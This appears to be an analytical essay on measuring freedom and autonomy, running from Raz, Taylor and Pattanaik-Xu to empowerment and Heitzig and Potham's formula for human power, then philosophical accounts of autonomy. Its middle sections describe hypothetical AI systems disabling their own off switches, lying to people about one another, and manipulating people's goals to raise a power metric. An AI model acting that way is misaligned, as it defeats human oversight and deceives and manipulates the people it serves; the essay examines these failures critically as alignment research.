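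The man in the pit might have thousands of options if we count every minute at which he could scratch his ear. To explain what he lacks, we have to say that work, friendship and travel matter more in a human life than when he scratches his ear. We share this judgement and can make it without asking him.

Raz goes further and claims that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so bad options don't add to its value. This would bring us closer to needing a full value model, because we would have to decide which options are good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds the claim too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. For example, someone can hardly choose to be an honest official if taking a bribe is impossible.

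Charles Taylor argues in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979) that measuring freedom requires considering how much the blocked actions matter to people, not just how many are blocked. A traffic light stops people many times a day, whereas a ban on worship may stop only a few actions a week, and none for people who aren't religious. Taylor imagines someone using such a count to defend communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights, as a freer country than Britain. The defence is absurd because worship matters far more to people than driving across a junction without stopping.

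We might try to explain the difference without saying that worship matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes Hillel Steiner's view that a person is unfree to do something only if other people make it physically impossible. He excludes threats because they make an action less desirable, not impossible, and he doesn't want freedom to depend on desires. On his view, the gunman's threat leaves his victim free to keep her money, and believers are free to worship until the police lock them up.

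Ian Carter also leaves desires out, but he counts combinations of actions, which lets him account for the effect of a threat. The gunman's victim can keep her money or walk home unharmed, but she can no longer do both. Suppose a believer can worship or stay at home on Sunday and can go to any of four places on Monday, which gives him 2 × 4 = 8 combinations. If anyone who worships on Sunday spends Monday in a cell, he has only 5 left, four that begin with staying at home and one that begins with worship. A red light removes only the combinations in which he crosses the road within the next minute.

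So a count can explain part of Taylor's comparison, but not what is special about worship. If the government imprisoned people for wearing yellow socks on Sundays, the believer would also go from 8 combinations to 5. Most people would find this law ridiculous, but they would not think it took away as important a freedom. To explain why, we need the shared judgement that religion matters more than socks, or the personal values of the people who live under the law.

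### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed what follows if a ranking of freedom ignores such judgements. They ask when one set of options, from which a person can pick one, gives her at least as much freedom as another set. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, notes that economists who set up the problem this way take the possible options as given and ignore negative freedom. The ranking is therefore the same whether a storm or a gunman removed the missing options.

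Pattanaik and Xu use three axioms, on top of the ordinary assumption that the ranking is consistent (if one set is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third):

- *No choice.* Any two sets that contain only one option give equal freedom.
- *Some choice.* Two different options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they compare.

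They prove that only one ranking satisfies all three, and it counts the options. It therefore gives the same rank to the choices of someone who can take a holiday by the sea, in the mountains or in Rome and someone who has to lose an eye, a hand or a foot.

1. By *no choice*, {sea} and {eye} give equal freedom. Adding the mountains to both, *independence* makes {sea, mountains} equal to {eye, mountains}.
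2. By *no choice*, {mountains} equals {hand}. Adding the eye to both makes {eye, mountains} equal to {eye, hand}. So {sea, mountains} equals {eye, hand}.
3. Adding Rome to both makes {sea, mountains, Rome} equal to {eye, hand, Rome}.
4. By *no choice*, {Rome} equals {foot}. Adding the eye and then the hand to both makes {eye, hand, Rome} equal to {eye, hand, foot}.

The three holidays therefore give as much freedom as the three mutilations, and the same method works for sets of any size. The remaining axiom, *some choice*, makes the result worse. It implies that {eye, foot} gives more freedom than {eye}, and adding the hand to both shows that {eye, hand, foot} gives more than {eye, hand}. Since {eye, hand} gives as much freedom as {sea, mountains}, someone choosing among three mutilations has more freedom than someone choosing between two holidays.

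In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), a reply to Pattanaik and Xu, Sen rejects value-neutral measures of freedom. He argues that a measure of freedom has to take account of preferences, because a person who has to choose among three things she considers dreadful has less freedom than one who can choose among three she considers excellent. He would give up the *no choice* axiom, which treats someone who can only go home as being as free as someone who can only go to prison, even if both want to go home.

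Pattanaik and Xu themselves doubted simple counting, and *independence* causes problems too. By *no choice*, a train and a blue car give equal freedom if each is the only way to travel. If we add a red car to both sets, *independence* implies that a train and a red car give no more freedom than a blue car and a red car. That seems wrong for the same reason as Raz's identical houses. We could treat the two cars as one option, since a traveller usually has no reason to care about colour, but then someone has to decide which differences count.

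If a measure of freedom uses the person's own preferences, her freedom depends on her personal values, and someone who has learned to want little may seem freer than she is. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu instead considered the preferences that a reasonable person might have. For example, we could pool the holidays and the mutilations and count only the options that a reasonable person might pick from all six. The holidays would score 3 and the mutilations 0. This method relies on shared judgement about who is reasonable, though nobody is likely to object in this case.

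Carter would separate how much freedom a person has from how good her options are. In *The independent value of freedom* (1995), he defends the view that freedom is valuable apart from the worth of the specific things it lets people do. On this view, the person facing mutilation has three options, even though her situation is horrible. It also makes sense to value options that nobody wants yet. For example, a student with no interest in music may be glad twenty years later that the conservatoire is still open.

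Pellegrino disagrees that freedom has this independent value. He thinks freedom matters only because of the value of the actions that people are free to perform, some of which would lose their value without it. An apology, for instance, is worth little if someone forces you to make it. On this view, adding worthless options to a set benefits no one.

There is also a political argument for counting options. A government that wants to stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life can't just use one group's view of which options are worth having to judge whether a policy has made people less free. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* argues that a neutral ranking must therefore include a component that only counts options. The same argument could appeal to designers who want a goal that protects human agency, and some computed measures of human power for AI systems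 also leave out what people want.

Carter gives a good reason to care about the number of options, but someone can have several options and still lack a real choice, as a torturer's victim might. Counting options avoids judging their worth only because it doesn't measure real choice, and someone must still decide when two options are different. To define a real choice, we need personal values, as Sen suggests, or shared judgement, as in the cases from Raz and Taylor.

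We don't need a full value model for the clear cases, since people with very different ideas of a good life can agree that the man in the pit has too little choice. But they may disagree about whether someone living in a village with one employer and a weekly bus has enough. To apply the definition there, someone would have to set a minimum amount of choice, and that minimum would be a designer's standard.

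## Measures of human power that ignore what people actually want

An AI system could use a ranking of option sets, like Pattanaik and Xu's, as its goal. If a computer can calculate how much power a person has, engineers can build a system that tries to increase that power without telling the system what the person wants to do with it. Heitzig and Potham have worked this idea out in detail, to explore whether an AI system that knows nothing about anyone's actual goals could be useful as well as safe. Their measure of power is an alternative to an older one called empowerment.

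### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the older measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted one goal that would suit any animal or robot, so that designers wouldn't have to invent and adjust a new one for each case. In its usual modern form, an agent's empowerment is the channel capacity between its actions and later states of the world, which is the largest mutual information between the two that any way of choosing actions could achieve. Suppose Ana has eight switches. If each turns on a different lamp, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the lamps come on at random whatever she does, it is 0.

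The original version of empowerment measured an agent's influence on what it would later sense, not on the world itself. Cannell (2022) points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an agent could score well by standing in front of a mirror, where every movement changes what it sees.

Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to build an assistant that tries to increase a person's influence instead of its own. It clears a path so that she can reach her goal herself, rather than carrying her there. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. It measures the influence a person has when she behaves as she normally does, not the most she could have if she behaved perfectly. Their assistants did better than earlier ones at clearing obstacles in a simulated grid,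 and they also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough period, increasing someone's empowerment guarantees her a certain average reward. The proof assumes that she can reach every state of the world and that her possible rewards are spread uniformly over those states. In the cooking game, this means that the cook is as likely to want a burnt dinner as a good one. The assistant can increase her empowerment without assuming anything about what she wants, but the proof that this helps her requires such an assumption.

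Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues that shows how such help can go wrong. An assistant in a grid world opened a door for another agent, the leader, and moved out of its way, which let the leader collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. The assistant did this without any information about the reward. But when it planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the leader's path, because an agent inside a tunnel has few places to go.

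Planning further ahead solved that problem, but people also want things that reduce their options for many years. A couple who decide to have a child, for instance, give up much of their free time and money. Maximising empowerment also limits an agent's plasticity, which is roughly how far its experience influences what it does. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a proof by David Abel that no agent can maximise both. So a person with as much control as possible would be less open to influence than she could be, and she might not want that.

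### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity is not clearly connected to attaining goals and does not account for people's mistakes. Their own AI system has models of how the world works and of how a person would act if she had a given goal, but no beliefs about which goal she has. They define a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Ana has a cup of tea.

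For each possible goal *g*, the system first calculates her capability *C*, which is

- 1 if she has already attained *g*, and
- otherwise γ times the value that it expects *C* to have one step later.

Because γ is slightly less than 1, *C* is the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a small reduction for delay. The system then combines her capabilities for all possible goals into a measure of her power:

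*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ.

If Ana can certainly get tea and certainly get coffee, both capabilities are 1 (ignoring the delay), so her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With *k* goals she can certainly attain, her power is log₂ *k* bits.

The exponent ζ has to be greater than 1 and makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Suppose Ana chooses between two coin tosses instead of two drinks. One gets her tea or cocoa, the other coffee or juice. She now has four goals with a capability of ½ each. Their squares add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, so her power is 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two certain drinks. If ζ were 1, both situations would score 1 bit. If a coin decided between tea and coffee whatever she did, the squares would add up to ½ and her power would be −1 bit. In general, someone who completely controls which of *k* outcomes occurs has a power of log₂ *k*, and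 someone who leaves all of them to chance has −log₂ *k*. This symmetry is one of Heitzig and Potham's reasons for choosing 2.

The formula follows from seven axioms. For instance, adding a goal that Ana has no chance of attaining must not change her power, and the power from two unrelated choices must add up. If Ana can choose between two drinks and, separately, between four chairs, she has eight combinations, and log₂ 8 = log₂ 2 + log₂ 4.

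The *neutrality* axiom keeps a person's wishes out of the formula. It requires that her power depend only on how many goals she can attain at each level of capability, not on which goals they are. Suppose one prisoner may see her children but can't have a yellow hat, while another may have the hat but can't see her children. If they are otherwise alike, the formula assigns them the same power.

This looks like the mistake in Pattanaik and Xu's ranking, which put a choice among three mutilations above a choice between two holidays. But the AI system also considers people's future power, and someone who has lost a hand can attain fewer goals afterwards, so it would have a reason to prefer the holidays. It would not have that reason if the harm did no lasting damage. Someone who can choose among three painful but harmless electric shocks has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of power at that moment, and someone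 choosing between two equally brief treats has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss such a case, but their formula gives this result if each shock and each treat is a separate goal.

### How the system would behave

Heitzig and Potham work out what a system would do if it tried to keep people's power high over time. Some of their results are proofs about small invented situations, and others are informal predictions. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a learning experiment in a simulated grid. In both papers, they call for tests with real people.

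One benefit is that the system wouldn't overwhelm people with options. Suppose a person looks for one item on a menu of *k* items and picks it with probability e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 2, she picks the right item 88% of the time from a menu of two, 60% from a menu of six and 13% from a menu of fifty. With ζ = 2, these menus give her 0.63, 1.09 and −0.22 bits of power. The menu of fifty is worse than having no choice, which scores 0. The system would therefore offer her about six items, whereas one that maximised empowerment in the older sense would offer as many as it could.

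It would also ask people to confirm their orders. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. If the system obeys immediately, her capability for either goal is about 0.89. If it asks her once to confirm and starts again when her two answers differ, her capability rises to 0.964. The system asks only once because a second request would lower her capability to 0.958, as the extra delay and extra chances of a slip would outweigh the benefit of catching more wrong orders. The system would also make binding promises about how it will respond to orders, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

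It would also sometimes disable its own off switch. In another example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. A working pause button gives her one more option, which is worth about 1 bit, but she loses 10 bits whenever she presses it. The system therefore keeps the button working only if it predicts that she will press it less than about one time in eleven, and otherwise disables it. In most versions of the example, it also disables a button that would destroy the system, because her loss would be permanent.

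Heitzig and Potham describe their system as corrigible, but its behavior is close to the opposite of what Soares and colleagues meant by the word. The more someone wants to stop the system, the less likely it is to let her stop it. The calculation counts the 10 bits of help as a loss even if she would rather manage alone.

The system might also mislead people about one another. Suppose Ana and Tom share a well that is running dry, and each will use less water only if the other seems to use hardly any. The system could exaggerate to each of them how little the other uses. Both would then use less, the well would last longer, and both would have more options next year. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, since the system would produce them only when they increase people's total power.

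As a remedy, they suggest penalising the system when people's beliefs about each other's behaviour differ from its own predictions. This would discourage the lie about how much water Ana and Tom use, but not a lie about how deep the well is. In any case, designers would have to add the penalty because they object to lying, and that objection doesn't follow from the aim of increasing people's power.

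### Which goals to count

The formula adds up capabilities over a list of possible goals, so its result depends on which goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state of the world to satisfy at least one goal on the list, which means designers can't just leave out the outcomes they dislike. But two lists that meet this requirement can still group the states into goals differently, and this can change the result.

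Suppose Ana has coffee and four blends of tea in her kitchen. If the list of goals contains only "tea" and "coffee", she has two goals and 1 bit of power. If it contains coffee and each blend of tea separately, she has five goals and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, although nothing in the kitchen has changed.

The difference can affect what the system does, for example when it has to clear a shelf and can throw out either the coffee or three of the four teas.

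| What is left | Power if "tea" is one goal | Power if each blend is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 bit | 2.3 bits |
| Coffee and one tea | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four teas and no coffee | 0 bits | 2 bits |

With the short list, it throws out three teas, but with the long list, it throws out the coffee, even if Ana drinks coffee every morning and can't tell one tea from another.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the general problem, though the example isn't theirs. They note that some goals come in many more variations than others, which could distort the measure by mistake or let someone manipulate it. As an alternative, they suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a different state. A model of Ana's kitchen that records which blend is in her cup has more states than one that records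 only whether she is drinking tea, and one that also records the cup's colour has more still. We would normally ignore the colour because of a shared judgement that people seldom care about it.

They also hope to take the list of goals from large language models, which have learned from human writing what sorts of things people want. The system would then need no data about Ana herself and wouldn't have to learn her personal values. But it would still need general statistics about what people want, and these would reflect what people write about. Wine drinkers have names for thousands of wines, so a list based on their writing might give far more weight to choosing a wine than to having clean water.

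### How people pursue their goals

To calculate Ana's capability for getting tea, the system has to predict what she would do if she wanted tea. It needs a rule that turns goals into behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann called a planner. They proved that nobody can discover a person's planner from her behaviour alone. Heitzig and Potham avoid inferring Ana's goals from her behaviour, but they assume the system already has a good planner for her.

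A bad planner would reverse the measure's results. Suppose the system assumes that Ana always orders the drink she doesn't want. A helper that brings whatever she orders would then seem to put both tea and coffee beyond her reach, and a helper that brings the opposite would seem to give her 1 bit of power. Her orders couldn't correct the system's assumption, so someone has to assume that people usually order what they want.

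That assumption is uncontroversial, but designers also have to decide how often people make mistakes, which β determines. Raising β from 2 to 3 increases the size of the best menu from about six items to about nineteen. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with a person's circumstances, and they note that this gives the system a reason to put people in circumstances where β is higher. If someone has two options, raising her β from 1 to 3 increases her power from about 0.10 to 0.86 bits. A good night's sleep might have this effect, and so might a drug that stopped her having second thoughts. Whether the drug helps her depends on whether her second thoughts are errors or part of thinking carefully, and a designer who treats every departure from a goal as an error has assumed that they are errors.

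In Heitzig and Potham's example of a suitable model, people act partly from habit and partly by deliberate choice, and they have expectations about what others will do. Heitzig and Potham call the parts that describe habits and expectations "semantically loaded", because these reflect social norms. They think language models already understand such norms. So the system needs more than structure, but the only information it needs about people is how they tend to behave.

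### Whose power counts for how much

When one system serves many people, it has to combine their power into a total. Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum runs over all the people. The parameter ξ determines how strongly the total protects those who have the least power. Suppose several people have 1 bit each, and the system could take away one person's only choice in order to give the others more. No gain to *k* others can make up for her loss if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. If ξ is 1, this protects her against gains to one other person. If ξ is 3, it protects her against gains to seven, however large those gains are.

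Other parameters determine how much the future counts, whether steady power is better than power that comes and goes, and how cautious to be when the outcome is uncertain. Heitzig and Potham call these parameters, together with γ, ζ and ξ, "normative", and each is a standard the designer chooses. They also expect disputes about who counts as human, like those welfare economists have had.

### Changing what someone wants

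The formula calculates Ana's capability for tea as if she wanted tea, and her capability for coffee as if she wanted coffee. It doesn't include what she actually wants. If someone changed her actual goal but left her equally able to get either drink, her power would stay the same.

We can check this with the helpers from the earlier comparison. The pushy helper puts coffee out of her reach, so her power falls from 1 bit to 0. The converting helper, which makes her want tea, would still bring coffee if she ordered it, so her power stays at 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula for power, as it did from Harms's.

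The measure detects some changes of this kind. If a helper got Ana addicted to gambling, a good model of her behaviour would predict that she would keep gambling even if her goal were to save for a house. Her capability for owning a house would fall, and so would her power. The measure misses only changes that leave her as capable as before.

The system also gains nothing directly from changing someone's goals, but it has no reason to avoid doing so, and changing people's habits could increase their power. Suppose Tom turns down every promotion and training course because he likes a quiet life. If the system could make him ambitious, he would acquire skills and money, and ten years from now he could attain many more goals than he can today. The system would have a reason to make him ambitious whether or not he wanted to be.

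Cannell argued that a safe AI system "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values" and only has to empower us. He reasoned that knowledge, wealth, health and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so a system can give people more of these without knowing how they will use them. He also thought that the values most at odds with empowerment were the most likely to change, so it would be dangerous to build them into a machine permanently.

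Byrnes complained that Cannell had dismissed the problem of manipulation. Cannell replied in the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and conceded that "empowerment is not the absence of being manipulated". He wrote that if an AI system tried to maximise people's empowerment, manipulating them might be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He added that every approach to alignment involves this trade-off, and that parents face it with their children.

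He is right that other goals, such as maximising happiness, can also give a system reasons to manipulate people. But people wanted an agency-protecting goal partly because it was supposed to forbid manipulation. Most adults also wouldn't accept being treated like children for the sake of their future options. If increasing people's power can require manipulating them, designers need a separate rule against manipulation and a definition of it.

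### Adding a guess about what people want

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system could start with no information about people's goals, estimate over time how likely each goal is, and give more weight to the likelier ones. By adjusting how fast it learns, designers could choose any balance between only empowering people and only helping them get what they want.

This would save Ana's coffee. Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to her wanting coffee and 2.5% to her wanting each of the four teas. If it weights the goals by these probabilities, keeping the coffee and one tea scores log₂ 0.925 ≈ −0.1, while keeping the four teas scores log₂ 0.1 ≈ −3.3. It therefore keeps the coffee even with the long list of goals. But it is now inferring what Ana wants and acting on the result, which makes it a value learner.

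The system may now also have an incentive to change Ana's mind. Suppose the coffee has run out, leaving only the four teas, which scores −3.3. If the system persuades Ana to want tea and updates its beliefs so that the teas together have a probability of 90%, the score rises to log₂ 0.9 ≈ −0.2. Designers could prevent this by making the system keep using its earlier beliefs about her. But then, if Ana came to prefer tea for her own reasons, the system would still protect her access to coffee.

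## Autonomy as acting on motives one accepts

If Ana comes to prefer tea for her own reasons, a system that keeps protecting her coffee is protecting something she no longer wants. But if the system talked her into tea, she might later be glad the coffee is still there. To tell these cases apart, we need to know when a preference is a person's own, a question that philosophers of autonomy have tried to answer.

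The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competency conditions, which cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which require that the desires and values a person acts on are really hers. According to procedural accounts, a desire for anything can be hers as long as she accepts it in the right way. If one of these accounts is correct, an AI system could respect people's autonomy without any view about what is worth wanting. Substantive accounts make certain values part of autonomy itself, and on the strictest of them, nobody can autonomously want to be a slave.

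Suppose Tom turns down promotions because he likes a quiet life. An AI system that is trying to increase his power then makes him ambitious, and he is delighted with the change. Is the ambition his own?

### Endorsing one's desires

Harry Frankfurt's answer depends on what Tom thinks of his own desires. People have desires about their desires, which philosophers call higher-order desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug, but he also wants that craving not to move him, so when he gives in he acts on a desire he rejects. A person acts freely when she is wholeheartedly behind the desire that moves her. Frankfurt meant this as an account of free will, but other philosophers adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

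Applying this account to Tom requires knowing what he personally values, but not deciding whether promotions are worth having.

One difficulty is what it means to "identify" with a desire. If it only means acknowledging the desire, the addict can identify with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, the account is too strict, since people have many traits that are authentically theirs and that they don't fully approve of. The account also leads to a regress. Tom's wish to be an ambitious person is another desire, and we can ask whether it is really his. If it is his only because a third desire supports it, we can ask the same about the third. Whoever gave Tom his ambition could also have given him the wish to be ambitious.

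Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes an exceptionally nice woman who worked hard to become that way. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and in the morning she acts on them. We can suppose that she has no reservations and that her new desires fit together well. Frankfurt accepted his view's implication that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that is well integrated with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele thinks it does matter, and that the woman isn't morally responsible for what she does that morning. His subject is responsibility, but the case is equally a problem for Frankfurt's account as a theory of autonomy, because she completely endorses her new motives.

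Cyr calls Frankfurt's account "structuralist" because it considers only how a person's mind is arranged when she acts. Manipulators can copy any such arrangement, so adding more structural conditions to the account won't rule out manipulation.

### Procedural independence

Gerald Dworkin added a requirement about how people reflect, which he called procedural independence. According to *Autonomy, ethical* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's reflection must be free from psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning, but she may then accept any values. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that she identify with her desires, and required only that she be able to ask whether she does.

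This gives the right result for the woman with the killer's values, since she got them through manipulation. But if manipulation is then defined as influence that reduces autonomy, the two definitions are circular, because autonomy already requires freedom from manipulation. "Unacceptable" conditioning has a similar problem. Every child undergoes some social conditioning, so Dworkin needs to say which kinds are acceptable, even though the theory is neutral about the values a person ends up with.

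The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes the distinction between influences that undermine autonomy and those that don't as "extremely elusive". Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine it. A designer could ban both while making hardly any contestable judgements, but the ban wouldn't cover an assistant that patiently talks Tom into becoming ambitious.

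### Asking whether the person would reject the motive

John Christman tried to let the person herself decide which influences are unacceptable. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the original version of his test, which has three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

1. she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention,
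2. her lack of resistance isn't due to something that inhibits self-reflection, and
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Mele pointed out that the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed, so it doesn't require her to be rational now. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require that too.

In a later version, which Christman sets out in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, whether a person acts autonomously on a desire depends on whether she would feel alienated from it if she reflected on it in light of its history. If she is alienated from it, she not only dislikes it but feels it as an outside force, wants to be rid of it and resists its effects. Christman imagines a woman who is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because of a kidnapping and torture she has forgotten. If she would disavow the cause on learning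 this, her autonomy is in doubt. The test concerns her attitude to the motive rather than to its history. Someone may think that her parents were too strict, for example, and still be content with the character their strictness gave her.

The test also avoids the trouble with identification, because a person can have mixed feelings about a trait without wanting to reject it. It requires more than an ability to reflect. Christman's unwilling addict fully understands his situation but is still not autonomous, because he can't change what he rejects.

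Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, regards the attention to history as a crucial advance. It helps with Tom's case. If he learned that a machine had made him ambitious in order to raise a number, he might be appalled and want his evenings back, in which case the ambition isn't his own. He might also consider it the best thing that ever happened to him. Christman's test relies on whichever reaction Tom would really have, so the result depends on Tom's values and not on anyone else's opinion of ambition.

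But the manipulators could have anticipated this. The woman with the killer's values may be delighted to learn what they did, because a ruthless killer has little respect for the soft-hearted person she used to be. If so, she has lost the values that would have made her object, and her new ones give her no reason to.

Christman would answer that the killer's reflection doesn't count. He excludes reflection influenced by factors that guarantee a particular result, such as torture, intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that severely limits people's chances to question things. The killer's values arguably guarantee the result too. But deeply held values usually affect how people judge where those values came from. A woman brought up to be kind will probably approve of that upbringing. To reject the killer's judgment of herself and accept the kind woman's, we need a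 standard for which influences distort reflection. Christman acknowledges that the condition needs refining, because everybody's self-reflection is distorted in some systematic ways.

Paul Benson gives a more realistic case, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. An eighteen-year-old student does well in her studies and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, cosmetics and body. She has so thoroughly absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had noticed it taking hold. No manipulator planned this, and she may be able to reason well. Christman could say that the fashion industry distorted her reflection, but he would again need a standard for what counts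 as distortion. People who disagree about upbringing will disagree about that standard, as Armstrong found with secular schooling.

In practice, a helper also can't observe how someone would react to a history she doesn't know. It could tell her that history and watch her reaction, but Christman warns that reflection can disturb what it examines. He describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided to stay, and reflection can have a similar effect within one person. A person's reflective judgment can also be wrong. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude breaks into cold sweats at the thought of his cousin Sue leaving, but because he is married, he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern. An assistant that believed him would misjudge what he cares about most.

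### What the person valued before

Mele's own condition doesn't ask what the woman with the killer's values would say about them. It compares them with the ones she had before. Roughly, she isn't responsible for an action if

- her old values, which she was responsible for having, ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and
- someone recently transformed them without her consent, so radically that nothing left of her old values could lead her to act otherwise.

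This condition applies to her even if she is grateful to the manipulators. It depends on the values she used to have, on the notion of manipulation, and on some view of when a change is radical. It would not apply to Tom if a system made him ambitious over ten years, but Mele presents it as one way to lose responsibility and doesn't claim it is the only way.

Mele requires only that people lack a certain kind of history. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, he thinks she could, other things being equal, hold those values autonomously. Athena could have the same values as someone whose mind manipulators rewrote last night. If Mele is right about both of them, a helper couldn't tell whether Tom's ambition is his own from even a perfect scan of his brain, and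 would have to know where the ambition came from.

### The deferential wife

Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife is a problem for all the procedural accounts. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his job and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. He doesn't defer to her in return. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. As Andrea Westlund observes, the wife seems unambivalent about this, so she is autonomous on Frankfurt's account. If she learned that her upbringing had made her deferential, she might think her parents had raised her well, and then she could pass Christman's test too.

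Many people feel that something is missing, and substantive accounts are attempts to identify it. Hill thinks the wife fails to respect herself as her husband's moral equal. Susan Babbitt says the wife's choices go against her objective interest in a life of autonomy. Babbitt thinks full information and perfect reasoning wouldn't help, because the wife sees being inferior to men as part of who she is.

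In Benson's later account, autonomy depends on a person's attitude to herself, not on the content of her choices. He describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her as mentally unstable. She comes to believe him, for reasons that the medical establishment of her day accepts, and loses confidence in her own judgement. She can still reason well, but according to Benson she lacks a sense of being competent to answer for her own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts like this weakly substantive, because they build in a value such as self-worth without ruling out any particular choice.

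Natalie Stoljar objects that Benson's student might pass his test for autonomy. The student may be ready to answer for her beauty treatments precisely because she thinks the fashion industry's rules apply to her. Stoljar favours a strong substantive account, on which an oppressive norm behind a preference can make it non-autonomous, however confidently the person defends it. Applying such an account requires judging which norms are oppressive.

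Marina Oshana holds that a person is autonomous only if she actually controls the important affairs of her life. A medieval serf is not autonomous, because his lord controls those affairs. Neither is a woman under the Taliban who may not support herself, has no legal custody of her children and can travel only with a male relative's permission, even if she accepts these rules. Oshana says the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she *is* subservient". By the same reasoning, a newly released prisoner who would rather return to prison is autonomous, provided that he is competent, since nobody controls him now. The account resembles Raz's demand for an adequate range of options, and it too requires a judgement about which affairs are important.

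### Preferences adapted to bad conditions

Tom's love of a quiet life might itself be suspect. Perhaps he once wanted promotion, was turned down, and stopped wanting it because that hurt less. Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, and illustrates it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them. For Elster, the change happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. This distinguishes it from learning, as when a fox tastes the grapes and finds them sour.

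Elster's definition describes a psychological process, so it is nearly value-free, but it leaves out people who never wanted anything better. Martha Nussbaum writes about poor working women in India who stay with violent husbands. One of them, Vasanti, thought that the abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum attributes such preferences to lifelong habit. But nearly all of us adapt to our circumstances by habit, and we don't worry about someone who likes fish because they grew up by the sea. We single out Vasanti's case because we share the easy judgement that nobody should have to put up with beatings.

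A woman who stays with an abusive husband may still be autonomous. Marilyn Friedman points out that she might stay because of religious norms about marriage that she has thought about and really cares about, though Friedman admits that choices made under such pressure are a less reliable guide to what people care about. Serene Khader goes further in separating whether a preference is adaptive from whether the person who has it is autonomous. She identifies adaptive preferences using a modest view of human flourishing, and holds that people can have them and still be autonomous. So a helper who finds that someone's preference is adaptive has a reason to improve that person's situation, but hasn't shown that the person's own view of it may be ignored.

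### The charge of paternalism

Critics of substantive accounts fear that kind of disregard. Respect for autonomy is supposed to forbid paternalism, which means interfering with someone against her will for her own good. If the Deferential Wife has no autonomy, this prohibition does not seem to protect her. An AI system that used a strong substantive account could overrule anyone whose values its designers considered servile, in the name of protecting her agency.

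Uma Narayan's work shows how such a system could go wrong. She describes Sufi Pirzadi women in India who live largely secluded at home and veil in public. They know that these practices limit their education and movement and leave them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and social standing the practices signify. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", and counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious impairment or outright coercion.

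Defenders of substantive accounts can reply that calling someone's autonomy diminished doesn't license anyone to overrule her without a further premise about when interference is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that respect often requires us to treat an adult as autonomous once she is above some threshold, even if we know that outside pressures severely limit her independence. Oshana's account also suggests a remedy other than interference. If the Taliban's rules deprive a woman of autonomy, the remedy would be to lift those rules, since overruling her wishes would only put her under someone else's control as well.

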